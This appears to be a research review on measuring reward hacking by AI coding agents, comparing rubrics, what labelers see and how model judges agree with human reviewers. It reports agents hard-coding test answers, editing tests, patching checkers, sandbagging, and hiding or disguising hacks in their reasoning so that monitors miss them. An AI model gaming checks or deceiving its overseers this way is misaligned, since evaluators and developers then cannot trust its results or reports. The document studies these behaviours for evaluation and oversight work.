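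Agents hacked these nine problems much more often than the 145 sound ones. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine and one of the 145, Claude Code on three of each, and Gemini CLI on two of the nine and none of the 145.

The researchers reviewed 27 cases by hand, including solutions that GPT-5 called heuristic but that passed every test. They then scored seven model judges on 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which they had confirmed as hacks.

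| Judge | False alarms, sound problems | Missed hacks, sound problems | False alarms, faulty problems | Missed hacks, faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Only 18 of the 308 submissions were for faulty problems, but they account for 27 of the judges' 38 errors. About 21% of the judges' verdicts were wrong on faulty problems, compared with 0.5% on sound ones. For GPT-5, the counts imply a kappa of about 0.5 on faulty problems and 0.9 on sound ones. Hacks were much more common on the faulty problems, which would normally raise kappa, so the rarity of hacks can't explain this gap.

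The good results on sound problems rest on only four hacks, judging by the rates for each category. A judge that missed half of all such hacks would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. The table also can't show any hack that every method missed.

Gabor and colleagues write that nearly all of GPT-5's errors on faulty problems were edge cases where there was a reasonable argument for its label. In those cases, the table mostly shows how often a judge made the same difficult decision as the researchers.

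### The disputed cases in EvilGenie

GPT-5 missed two hacks, both on a problem that requires positive integers in the answer. One faulty test expects "3 0" for the input 27, although 0 isn't positive. An example test expects −1 for the input 1, not "1 0". Codex wrote a special rule that returns the cube root and 0 for any perfect cube except 1. Gabor and colleagues labeled this a hack because the agent chose to pass the tests instead of writing a correct program. The judges did not see the tests, so the rule may have looked like an honest mistake. However, Codex's code includes a comment about what the tests expect.

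GPT-5 also wrongly flagged as hacks two solutions to problems with overly strict tests. One problem's tests require an exact number of decimal places, which varies between tests. Claude's code calculates the answer, checks whether it is close to one of the expected values, and if so prints that value in the expected format. Gabor and colleagues did not consider this a hack, because Claude had solved the problem and tailored only the formatting.

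In both examples, the agent wrote code to match particular test results. Codex had to give a wrong answer to pass, while Claude only had to format a right answer. The judges' prompt didn't make this distinction, though a rubric could. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't anticipated the problem with the wrong test.

The prompt's lists of true reward hacks and heuristics also overlap, so a judge could put the same code in either category. The first list includes "hardcoding outputs", which means returning specific outputs for known test inputs without solving the general problem. The second includes "pattern matching on inputs", which means detecting test patterns and returning answers computed in advance, which "may be valid optimization".

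The researchers' descriptions of GPT-5's remaining false alarm also differ. The main text describes a legitimate solution that GPT-5 called heuristic because it contained an adjustable parameter. An appendix, apparently referring to the same submission, describes a heuristic that GPT-5 mistook for a hack.

Whether heuristics count as reward hacks makes the largest difference to the results. Suppose an agent solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually correct. It may be making an honest attempt at partial credit, or it may have noticed that the tests reward this answer. GPT-5 labeled 7 of Claude Sonnet 4's 154 runs (4.5%) as strict reward hacks. If heuristics count, the total is 39 (25.3%).

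This makes it hard to compare studies. Gabor and colleagues note that Anthropic's classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs on Anthropic's coding tasks, but that Anthropic did not explain whether heuristics counted as hacks. The 14% falls between EvilGenie's two figures. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic's tasks led to more hacking than EvilGenie's or Anthropic used a broader definition.

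Deleting the test files is a less important case. Gemini did this on five or six problems (the paper gives both numbers) and always submitted correct code. Gabor and colleagues think Gemini had learned to clean up test files it had written itself. If the five deletions in their main results counted as hacks, Gemini's hack rate on sound problems would rise from 0.7% to 4.1%.

Claude hard-coded test cases on three sound problems, and Gabor and colleagues counted all three as hacks. They report that in many of its hard-coding attempts, Claude later tried to write a legitimate solution. Under the *BAITBENCH* prompt, the label would depend on whether the final submission still contained the hard-coded answers. EvilGenie gives agents ten minutes, and Gabor and colleagues suggest that with more time an agent might replace those answers with a correct solution. A longer limit could then reduce the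 number of submissions labeled as hacks, even if agents tried hard-coding just as often.

### Counting the same transcripts under another rule

The best way to measure the effect of a rubric's wording would be to give labelers the same transcripts, randomly assign them different rubrics, and compare how often they agree under each one. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with coding transcripts, so the evidence is indirect. For example, the two EvilGenie figures for Claude Sonnet 4 show that the definition changes the reward-hacking rate, but not how it affects agreement.

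In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) ran eight models five times each on nine EvilGenie problems with faulty or overly strict tests, for 360 runs per condition. In some conditions the agents had a tool for reporting faulty tests, a written policy against hard-coding and test tampering, or both.

Gomez counted a run as a reward hack if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed a test file, even if its code was correct. GPT-4o looked for hard-coding in the final code, while an automatic check compared the test files before and after the run. Without any intervention, 85 runs (23.6%) counted as hacks, 50 for hard-coding and 35 for changing a test file.

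Gomez also found that the agent had submitted correct code in 30 of the 35 runs where it changed a test file. An outcome-based rule that excluded these runs would leave 55 hacks, or 15.3%. The right-hand column applies this rule to all four conditions, assuming none of the excluded runs also contained hard-coding.

| Condition | Act-based rule | Excluding test edits with correct code |
|---|---|---|
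| No intervention | 85 (23.6%) | 55 (15.3%) |
| Reporting tool | 54 (15.0%) | 38 (10.6%) |
| Written policy | 35 (9.7%) | 17 (4.7%) |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 13 (3.6%) |

Under either rule, the two interventions together reduce hacking by about three-quarters. But with a policy already in place, the reporting tool appears more useful under the act-based rule, where adding it eliminates 16 hacks, than under the outcome-based rule, where it eliminates 4.

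The choice also affects some models more than others. Across the four conditions, 46 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 180 runs were hacks under the act-based rule. The model edited test files in 24 runs and submitted correct code in 23 of them. Excluding those 23 would halve its total. Four of the eight models never edited a test file, so their totals would not change.

Gomez chose the act-based rule because it matched the policy given to the agents, because Gabor and colleagues had treated a similar case the same way, and because an outcome-based label depends on how one checks whether the code is correct. The last concern is reasonable in general but caused little trouble in this study. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 separately wrote programs to check solutions to all nine problems, and their checks showed no genuine disagreement across 424 disputed runs.

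CAISI's experience comes closer to showing that wording affects the labelers themselves. After CAISI clarified the rules in its task instructions, giving its model judges the new instructions in place of the old ones reduced their false alarms. The judges also did best when the rubric included concrete examples of what to flag and what not to flag. But CAISI does not report how much either change helped, and the first changed the task instructions that the judges read, not the rubric.

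### Narrow and broad rubrics

The main argument for a narrow rubric is that labelers will probably agree more often. If only blatant hard-coding and test tampering count as hacks, labelers don't have to decide whether a heuristic was an honest effort. The EvilGenie judges' good results on sound problems fit this argument. So does the study by Deshpande and colleagues, whose reviewers rejected more samples of the more subjective kinds of hack. A narrow rubric may also produce fewer false alarms, which matters most when hacks are rare.

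But a narrow rubric can exclude the behavior that matters most. On EvilGenie's sound problems, at least two of Claude's three hard-coding attempts failed the visible tests, while three of its heuristics passed every test, including the held-out ones. The strict count includes the failed hard-coding and leaves out the heuristics, which is the reverse of what someone needs to judge whether a benchmark score is inflated.

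Broad rubrics can also reveal conduct that a correct result would hide. Across Gomez's four conditions, agents edited a test file in 95 runs but disclosed the edit in their submitted answer in only 3 of them. Most of these agents submitted correct code, but a developer may still want to know that a coding agent changes tests without telling anyone.

Agreement depends less on how much a rubric covers than on whether the labeler can observe the facts that decide the label. Gomez's rule covers even helpful test edits, but a program can detect them without any judgment. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' rule about passing a wrong test is also easy to apply, although it covers agents that meant no harm. A narrow rubric that required proof of intent could produce a lot of disagreement.

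The best definition of a reward hack depends on how the rate will be used. To correct a benchmark score, an evaluator needs to know whether the agent's conduct raised it. To study how agents behave under pressure, failed and abandoned attempts matter too. One solution is to record whether the agent tried to cheat separately from whether the attempt raised its score. NIST describes how CAISI's judges score each type of cheating and can add an "unintended solution" flag when the cheating led directly to success. Researchers can then publish both a narrow and a broad count, as Gabor and colleagues did for Claude Sonnet 4.

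Separate records still leave some decisions to the labeler. The file check in Gomez's study shows that an agent changed a test, and the correctness check shows whether its code works. Neither shows whether the agent was trying to repair the test or just make it pass.

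## Final code, action log or reasoning trace: what the labeler sees

Labelers who share a rubric can still disagree because they see different parts of the transcript. Some see only the agent's final code. Others also see the action log, which records the agent's commands and file edits and the output they returned. A third group sees the reasoning trace as well.

### Final code

A labeler can spot many hacks in the submitted code, such as a list of stored answers, a patched timer like the one in MALT, or a function that returns a result without computing anything.

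*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* labels hacks from the submitted files alone. A program searches the files for three tricks: ending the test process with a success signal before any test can fail, returning an object that Python treats as equal to everything, and adding a configuration file that changes failures to passes in the test report. An episode counts as a hack if the program finds at least one trick, the ordinary tests pass, and a stricter checker that the tricks don't work on rejects the code. The researchers inspected 400 episodes that met this rule, and all 400 were hacks. They did not report a similar check of the other episodes. Some of their agents also hard-coded test answers, which the rule doesn't count.

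Final code doesn't show where a solution came from, because an agent that copies a published fix can submit the same lines as one that worked it out. The code can also be hard to interpret on its own. In EvilGenie, for example, GPT-5 missed hacks because it had not seen the test cases.

### The action log

The action log covers everything the agent did before it submitted. It can show that the agent edited a test, downloaded an answer, or ran the scorer repeatedly to learn what it rewards. Some of these actions are not visible in the submission, as in the *BAITBENCH* episodes where only the log shows that the agent used forbidden answers.

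*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 hacks by command-line agents on 331 tasks with weak checks. In 529 of them, the agent read the checker's source code or an answer key. In 428, it replaced or patched system programs or standard libraries. A labeler who saw only a solution file could miss both kinds of hack.

Many suspicious commands also occur in honest work, such as when programmers open test files to find out why their code fails. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small classifier on the commands and terminal output from Terminal Wrench, without the agents' words. The hacks it caught often included commands that searched for the checking script or for stored secrets, while those it missed mostly contained ordinary file browsing. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the other transcripts, it caught 23%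 of hacks, and a version that was also given the agents' words caught 83%. The classifier is tiny compared with a language model, so a more capable labeler could probably catch more hacks from the same log.

### The reasoning trace

Suppose an agent changes the expected value in a test. The edit looks like a repair if the agent worked through the specification in its reasoning trace and concluded that the test was wrong, but like a hack if it wrote that it couldn't get the code to pass and would change the test instead. The final code and the action log could be identical in both cases.

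A trace can also expose a hack even if the agent never states its purpose. In the coding experiments of *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a judge that read only the reasoning caught hacks when the agent had drafted its solution there. It failed when the reasoning shrank to short, uninformative phrases. A stronger judge helped only when the reasoning contained evidence of the hack.

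Agents don't always describe their hacks candidly. In one part of the multi-agent study, the researchers described the three tricks in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's prompt and trained the model on coding problems. When the prompt asked the model to hack, its reasoning openly described the trick in 98% of its hacks. When the prompt told it not to hack, it still hacked, but its reasoning described the trick in fewer than 1% of cases. A smaller Qwen model, whose prompt called such hacks misaligned, presented 61% of its hacks as something legitimate. A labeler who relied on the reasoning would judge these agents very differently, although all of them hacked.

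An agent's stated reasoning can sway model judges, even when it is false. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on web-browsing tasks by rewriting an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions and the resulting screens unchanged. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. In one example, the agent chose the wrong check-in date for a hotel, and the judge identified the error. After the researchers added a false statement that the agent had selected the right date, the judge labeled the attempt a success. Warning judges not to trust the agent's account reduced such errors but didn't eliminate them. The judges weren't labeling reward hacks, but false reasoning in a coding transcript could mislead a judge in the same way.

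In a sample of model judges' explanations, Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges missed some hacks because they relied too heavily on the agent's apparent awareness of what it was doing. Judges that examined the agent's justifications more thoroughly were more often right about some kinds of hack. This suggests that reading the justifications can help a judge if it checks them against the agent's actions.

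Excuses and admissions also appear outside the reasoning trace. In MALT, the agent that slowed the clock described the trick in a code comment, so a labeler could have learned of it without seeing any reasoning.

### MALT and the effect of hiding the trace

METR built MALT from 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Human reviewers checked 2,690 of them. They confirmed 1,014 as benign and found a behavior that could threaten an evaluation in the other 1,676. In 1,505 of those, METR had prompted the agent to misbehave, mostly by sandbagging. Only 98 transcripts in MALT are labeled as unprompted reward hacking, and they have 103 such labels because five transcripts have two each.

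METR presumes the remaining 8,229 transcripts are benign but estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, five times the number of known hacks, although the errors could involve any of the behaviors METR looked for. METR therefore tested its judges only on the reviewed transcripts.

The judges scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, and METR compared the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate transcript, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5, and ranking every hack above every legitimate transcript would give 1. Unlike kappa, AUROC doesn't depend on how common hacks are. The best judge, GPT-5, reached 0.96.

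AUROC also doesn't depend on a cutoff, but an evaluator who wants yes-or-no labels has to choose one. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best judge caught 87% of hacks.

METR then hid the reasoning traces from the judge. The judge's ability to detect reward hacks changed little, but it became clearly worse at detecting sandbagging. METR's explanation is that an attempted reward hack has to appear in the agent's output, such as its code, while an agent can underperform on purpose without showing any sign of it outside its reasoning.

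The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak because few of the hacks had a visible trace. METR's table of labels lists 45 such hacks, and 24 of them are labeled only as ignoring the task's instructions. METR's example of that label is an agent that wrote its own training data when the task forbade it, a violation that is easy to see without the trace.

With 45 hacks, even a large effect could fail to be statistically significant. Suppose hiding the traces made the judge miss five hacks it had caught before and catch no new ones. Its detection rate would fall by 11 percentage points, but McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.06.

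The scarcity of traces also affects the 0.96. Of the 98 hacks, 53 have no visible trace, and 44 of those are by OpenAI's o3. Of the 1,014 reviewed benign transcripts, 1,012 have a trace, and nearly all of them are by Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect how these agents write and work rather than whether they hacked.

METR also tested whether the style of the reasoning mattered. It had a model rewrite the traces to be shorter, vaguer, in a mixture of languages, or full of irrelevant musings, and the judges did about as well as before. But METR told the model to keep the important content, so the test doesn't show what would happen if agents stopped writing that content down.

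### The same hacks with less and less text

Terminal Wrench provides a much larger comparison. Bercovich and colleagues obtained 3,632 hacks by instructing agents to look for ways to pass the checks without doing the task as intended. They then had GPT-5.4 give three versions of each hack transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It also scored 2,352 legitimate transcripts from agents that had not received the instruction.

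The first version was the full transcript. For the second, the researchers removed the hacking instruction and had a model reword the agent's messages to remove explicit mentions of hacking. For the third, they also removed the instruction but blanked all of the agent's messages, leaving only its commands and their output. The last column shows the share of hacks the judge caught when the cutoff allowed false alarms on 5% of legitimate transcripts.

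| What the judge saw of each hack | AUC | Hacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, including the hacking instruction | 0.968 | 82.4% |
| Instruction removed, agent's messages reworded | 0.947 | 61.9% |
| Instruction removed, agent's messages blanked | 0.917 | 44.0% |

As Belenky and colleagues point out in their June 2026 analysis, the first row is a poor baseline, so the comparison doesn't establish that the agent's words account for almost half of the detections. In that row's transcripts, the judge could read an instruction to hack, which no legitimate transcript contained. A simple classifier that used only the words in the first two steps reached an AUC of about 0.97, as high as GPT-5.4's.

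The second and third rows make a fairer comparison. They differ in the agent's reworded text, and detection falls from 62% in the second to 44% in the third. Belenky and colleagues still found possible references to the hacking assignment in 1,246 of the 3,632 reworded transcripts, such as an agent calling itself an authorized "Red Team" agent. Their filter was deliberately strict, so some of these transcripts probably contained no such reference.

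Such leftovers could have made the reworded hacks too easy to catch. To check, Belenky and colleagues dropped the suspect transcripts and ran GPT-5.4 on 223 of the remaining hacks and 219 legitimate transcripts. It caught 71% of the hacks at a 5% false positive rate, with an AUC of 0.951. The judge did no worse than before, so the leftovers probably don't explain its earlier result. However, the new set was small, and they had only the judge's prompt, not the original software. They also didn't rerun the judge on the blanked transcripts.

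The rewording might also have made the text less useful than ordinary reasoning. An agent that hacks on its own initiative might write plainly that it is going to fake the output, and the rewording was meant to remove such statements.

Another problem with all three rows is that Bercovich and colleagues changed only the hacks, while the judge's average score for legitimate transcripts stayed at 0.178. In the third condition, GPT-5.4 was comparing silent hacks with legitimate transcripts in which the agent still explained itself. A labeler who never sees the agents' messages would also have to judge legitimate transcripts without them. That might cause more false alarms, because odd commands would appear without their innocent explanations, or fewer, because the labeler would see less suspicious-sounding talk.

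The large fall in detection also depends on the strict cutoff. With all messages blanked, the judge's scores for hacks still averaged 0.82. Since it caught 44% of them and no score can exceed 1, the hacks it missed must have averaged at least 0.68. The judge still scored most of these as suspicious, but below a cutoff set to allow very few false alarms. This is why AUC fell by only 0.05 while detection fell by almost half.

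The effect varied by agent and by type of hack. AUC fell from 0.964 on the full version to 0.881 on the blanked version for hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 0.980 to 0.954 for hacks by GPT-5.4. Rewording the messages lowered AUC most for two types of hack that resemble honest work: using a trivially simple method that happens to pass, and following the letter of the specification while violating its intent.

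*A False Average* (2026), which uses Terminal Wrench's environments and judge, offers a way to reconcile these results with MALT's. Most hacks are visible in the agent's actions, so removing the reasoning has a modest effect on average. In a smaller group, the hack is a simple shortcut and the agent's stated intent is the main sign of it. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning but left every action unchanged, detection collapsed only in this group. An average over all hacks can therefore make traces seem almost irrelevant even if they decide the label in the most disputed cases.

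### Agreement about what the reasoning discloses

Labelers can also read a trace to decide how openly an agent discussed its hack. In the multi-agent study, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 labeled the reasoning in 491 confirmed hacks by a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B that had learned to hack during training. Each judge saw the reasoning, the submitted code and the name of the trick, and was told in its prompt that the code was a reward hack.

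The judges gave the agent's reasoning one of three labels. The reasoning "acknowledges" the hack if a reader could see the trick in it, even if the agent described the trick neutrally. It "hides" the hack if it reads like an ordinary attempt at the problem. It "disguises" the hack if it gives the trick a false purpose, for instance by calling the trick a security measure. The researchers counted hiding and disguising as deceptive.

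The study had one human labeler, who labeled a random 150 of the 491 episodes without seeing the judges' answers. Agreement and kappa below are for those 150 episodes, while the rates at which the judges labeled episodes deceptive are for all 491.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning labeled deceptive | 30.1% | 34.8% | 35.4% | 24.0% |
| Agreement with the person | 93.3% | 89.3% | 87.3% | – |
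| Cohen's kappa | 0.829 | 0.739 | 0.699 | – |

The person had the lowest deceptive rate, but on a different set of episodes. If the label is treated as deceptive or not, the kappas imply that the judges' rates on the shared 150 episodes were roughly 29%, 32% and 35%. The judges therefore seem to have labeled more of the same episodes deceptive than the person did. They also agreed closely with one another, all three giving the same label to 92.3% of the 491 episodes.

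These kappas measure agreement on the agent's purpose, in the limited sense of whether it disclosed what it was doing, not agreement on whether it hacked. A labeler who has to find the hack first has a harder task. A "hides" label also doesn't prove that the agent meant to conceal anything. The agents' prompt asked for brief reasoning, so an agent could have omitted the trick because it wrote very little.

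The same study shows how badly a labeler could do with the reasoning alone. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that, after this training, the two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks in their reasoning, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did so for almost 100%. The comparison with a human labeler covered only the larger Qwen model, so the Llama and Gemma figures depend only on Claude's judgment. The researchers' program had found all of these hacks in the submitted files.

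### How much a label should depend on the trace

Supporters of reading traces argue that some questions about intent can't be settled any other way. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that when AI systems reason in human language, people can monitor that reasoning for an intent to misbehave. They acknowledge that such monitoring misses some misbehavior and may not remain possible. The sandbagging result in MALT supports the case for traces, since judges did worse without them when the label depended on the agent's purpose. Terminal Wrench also supports it, since the most innocent-looking hacks became harder to detect when the researchers removed explicit mentions of hacking.

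The argument against relying on the trace is that the label fails if the model reasons without writing its reasoning down. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes hacks that a judge reading the text has trouble catching because the agent never states its intention. This problem may be growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it relies on imperfect proxies.

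A rubric that required a stated intent to cheat would distort reported hacking rates as well as individual labels. A newer model that hacked just as often as its predecessor but wrote less could get a lower rate. Comparisons between developers would also be less reliable, because some don't show their models' reasoning. A labeler might have to label many of the 44 hacks by o3 in MALT as clean for lack of evidence.

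An incriminating trace doesn't prove that an agent hacked, either. Belenky and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score 248 transcripts in which agents received the hacking instruction but did not earn a reward by hacking. The median suspicion score was 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary legitimate transcripts. Some of these agents may have tried to hack and failed, but in the full dataset about half of such transcripts are honest solutions. Belenky and colleagues consider the high scores correct because the agents' reasoning refers to the adversarial assignment. For a labeler counting actual hacks, though, many of these scores would be false alarms, because an agent can discuss a hack and then decide against it.

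The second argument is the stronger basis for a labeling rule. When the code or the action log shows a hack, the label shouldn't depend on whether the agent admitted it. The trace is still useful when the conduct is ambiguous, but it is better evidence for a hack than against one. If an agent writes that it will fake the output and then does so, a labeler has good reason to call the episode a hack. The labeler learns much less when the agent writes nothing or gives an innocent explanation.

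One practical approach is to label each transcript without the trace, then with it, and keep both labels. The differences would show how many hack labels depend on the agent's own account. *A False Average* describes a similar earlier proposal for model judges, which is to score the reasoning and the actions separately and then combine the scores.

All of these comparisons changed what a model saw. No published study appears to have shown people the same coding transcripts with and without reasoning traces, so the effect on human labels is unknown. Traces might help people agree by pointing them to the important line in a long log, or they might divide people who trust the agent's explanation from those who don't.

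An experiment could randomly assign reviewers to read transcripts with or without the reasoning traces, removing the traces from legitimate transcripts as well as hacks. Without such data, we can't assume that a kappa from people who read the traces holds for people who saw only code. It is also unclear how to score a judge that can't see the traces against human labels that relied on them, because some of its apparent errors may come from missing evidence.

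## Where model labelers depart from human labelers

The most detailed comparison of people and models on this task uses TRACE, a dataset of 517 synthetic coding transcripts that Deshpande and colleagues released in January 2026. Of these, 268 contain a reward hack and 249 do not. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the transcripts as conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging 26 messages each. For the hacks, the researchers picked from a list of 54 types and told the model to keep the hack subtle and let it emerge gradually. For the benign transcripts, they asked for honest work that a reader would need some effort to recognize as honest.

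### The human labels in TRACE

The three software engineers who reviewed the transcripts each had at least two years in industry. They recorded whether each transcript contained a hack, what type of hack it was, how realistic the episode seemed and how hard the hack was to find. The average difficulty was 2.5 on a five-point scale, where 2 means a few minutes of review and 3 means about 15 minutes.

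In their table of results, Deshpande and colleagues report a kappa of 0.776 for whether there was a hack and 0.820 for the type of hack. In the text they quote only 0.82, next to the share of transcripts that the reviewers accepted, so a reader could mistake it for agreement on whether a hack occurred. The 0.776 figure is the right comparison for a judge that answers yes or no.

Reviewers rejected about 120 of roughly 640 transcripts, and discarding these may have raised even the kappa of 0.776, because people are more likely to disagree about a transcript that one of them finds unconvincing. Suppose two reviewers had a kappa of 0.776 on the remaining 517, which means they disagreed on about 58. If they also disagreed on 40% of the discarded transcripts, their kappa on the full set would be about 0.67.

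The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers calculated kappa before or after discarding transcripts. If they calculated it before, the discarding didn't inflate the figure. But an automated check had already screened the transcripts for realism and for whether a reader could detect the hack, so the engineers never saw some of the hardest cases. One advantage of the filtering is that when a model disagrees with the remaining labels, competent people are less likely to be split on that transcript.

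### What a score of 45% means

Deshpande and colleagues tested six models as judges. The best, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several at once. Detection Rate is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks found, although the paper describes the 63% as that share in one passage.

An F1 score combines the share of hacks a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. For hacks, it equals 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of hacks flagged, FP the number of legitimate transcripts flagged and FN the number of hacks missed. The same formula gives an F1 score for legitimate transcripts, and macro F1 is the average of the two. Very different judges can have the same macro F1, as these hypothetical judges show on TRACE's mix of 268 hacks and 249 legitimate transcripts.

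| Hypothetical judge | Hacks flagged | Legitimate transcripts flagged | Macro F1 | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Very cautious | 12% | 0% | 45% | 0.12 |
| Flags almost everything | 90% | 85% | 45% | 0.05 |
| Cautious | 35% | 0% | 63% | 0.34 |
| Equally accurate on both | 63% | 37% | 63% | 0.26 |

Taken at face value, the best judge scored lower on single transcripts than a coin flip would. But a judge can score low even when all its flags are correct, if it flags only a few of the hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision, meaning that every transcript it flagged was a hack, but it missed most of the hacks. An evaluator could therefore trust its flags but could not assume that unflagged transcripts were free of hacks.

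Claude also improved more than any other model when it read ten transcripts together instead of one at a time. Comparison may help a judge see what ordinary work looks like, and the judges identified the type of hack better when more of the transcripts in a group were benign. The prompt may also explain part of the gain. The researchers appear to have used the same prompt in both settings, but it is worded for multiple transcripts and includes an instruction to find "outliers", which makes little sense for a single transcript. A prompt written for single transcripts might have produced a score above 45%.

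### Models that agree with each other and not with people

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.812. This is slightly higher than the engineers' agreement with each other. The two figures together imply that the models flagged roughly 40% or 60% of the transcripts, so their agreement doesn't come from clearing nearly all of them.

Three runs of the same model agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.795, so replacing one model with another changed the labels no more than rerunning the same model. All the models agreed much less with the human labels. The best score, 63%, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.3 with the human labels on an even mix of hacks and legitimate transcripts.

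Models can agree with each other much more than with the correct labels when they make the same mistakes. For example, a set might contain 100 hacks and 100 legitimate transcripts, where 60 of the hacks are of a kind that every model labels legitimate. Each model catches 95% of the other 40 hacks and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate transcripts, with these remaining errors independent across models. Two such models would agree on 96% of the transcripts, with a kappa of 0.88, but each would have a kappa of only 0.36 with the correct labels. A majority vote across more models would still miss all 60 hacks.

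Low agreement between models shows that some of them are wrong, since opposite verdicts can't both be correct, but high agreement shows only that they rarely make mistakes the others don't share. In the human audit of *BAITBENCH*, for instance, the human label sometimes contradicted a verdict that both judges shared. *Incident-Arena* similarly cautions that its own comparison of judges is descriptive and isn't evidence that any judge is more accurate.

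Human labelers can also share a blind spot, but TRACE's human labels have some independent support because the researchers had told Claude which transcripts should contain a hack.

### How much a second judge adds

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far model judges share errors. Their judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared each choice with a trusted label. They then calculated the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is:

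n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ten judges built from five small open-weight models, the correlation was 0.21 and the effective number of judges was about 3.5. The table gives results for other groups on the same 400 response pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
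| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six models from the two rows above, plus the five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. A vote among them was only about one percentage point more accurate than the average member. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent but lowered the vote's accuracy, so variety alone isn't a good reason to choose a judge.

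One possible explanation is that some items are hard for everyone. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by the open-weight models' results, and the correlation between leading models on these pairs barely changed. That measure may not capture what is hard for a much stronger model, and they don't claim to have found the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. In that study, models from the same developer were especially similar, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation across companies as within one.

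Neither study measured labels of reward hacks, so the 0.56 may not apply to them. If it did, a panel of three judges like CAISI's would provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A statistical test that counted each verdict as a separate observation would then overstate the certainty of a difference in hacking rates.

Models might also agree with each other more than with people for reasons other than shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern among judges that graded work against written rubrics, including some that weren't ordinary language models. The paper lists several possible causes that its data can't distinguish. For example, the judges may have read the rubric too literally, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case the models lacked information that the people had.

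### A check by two contractors

A 2025 experiment shows how labels can pass a check by models and still fail one by people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on reward hacks that did little harm, to see whether it would then commit more harmful ones. OpenAI's o3 wrote the scenarios, which covered many kinds of work besides coding, and short programs that decided whether a response was a hack. Before using a scenario, the researchers had a model check the programs for mistakes and required the programs to agree well enough with a model's labels for sample responses.

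Two contractors then checked 50 scenarios that had passed. In 7 of them, at least one program had a major inaccuracy, which the instructions defined as giving the wrong answer for plausible responses. Another 30 had only minor inaccuracies, which affected unusual responses.

The contractors also checked whether each scenario offered a chance to hack. All 25 scenarios that were supposed to offer one did. But of the 25 that were supposed to offer none, 3 did and another 5 were ambiguous. A model that took one of those opportunities could get the wrong label, because the researchers had assumed there were none.

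The contractors each read different scenarios, so the check doesn't measure agreement between humans. It also tested programs written by a model rather than a model reading transcripts. Still, all 7 faulty scenarios had passed a filter based on agreement between a model's programs and a model's labels.

### Hacks that the judges excused

Deshpande and colleagues read each model's reasoning on 34 random transcripts to find out what the judges in TRACE got wrong. They found three recurring mistakes.

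Model judges often cleared a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. One judge wrote that "the user explicitly accepted this", although the user had not noticed the hack. Acceptance is a good reason to clear an agent only if the user understood what they were accepting. For example, a user who asks for faster code but agrees to a longer time limit instead has changed the task. If the agent extended the limit and the user saw only that the tests passed, the task is still to make the code faster, and the agent has not done that.

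Judges also excused agents that admitted taking a shortcut, such as writing inefficient code, although the admission doesn't undo the gain in score.

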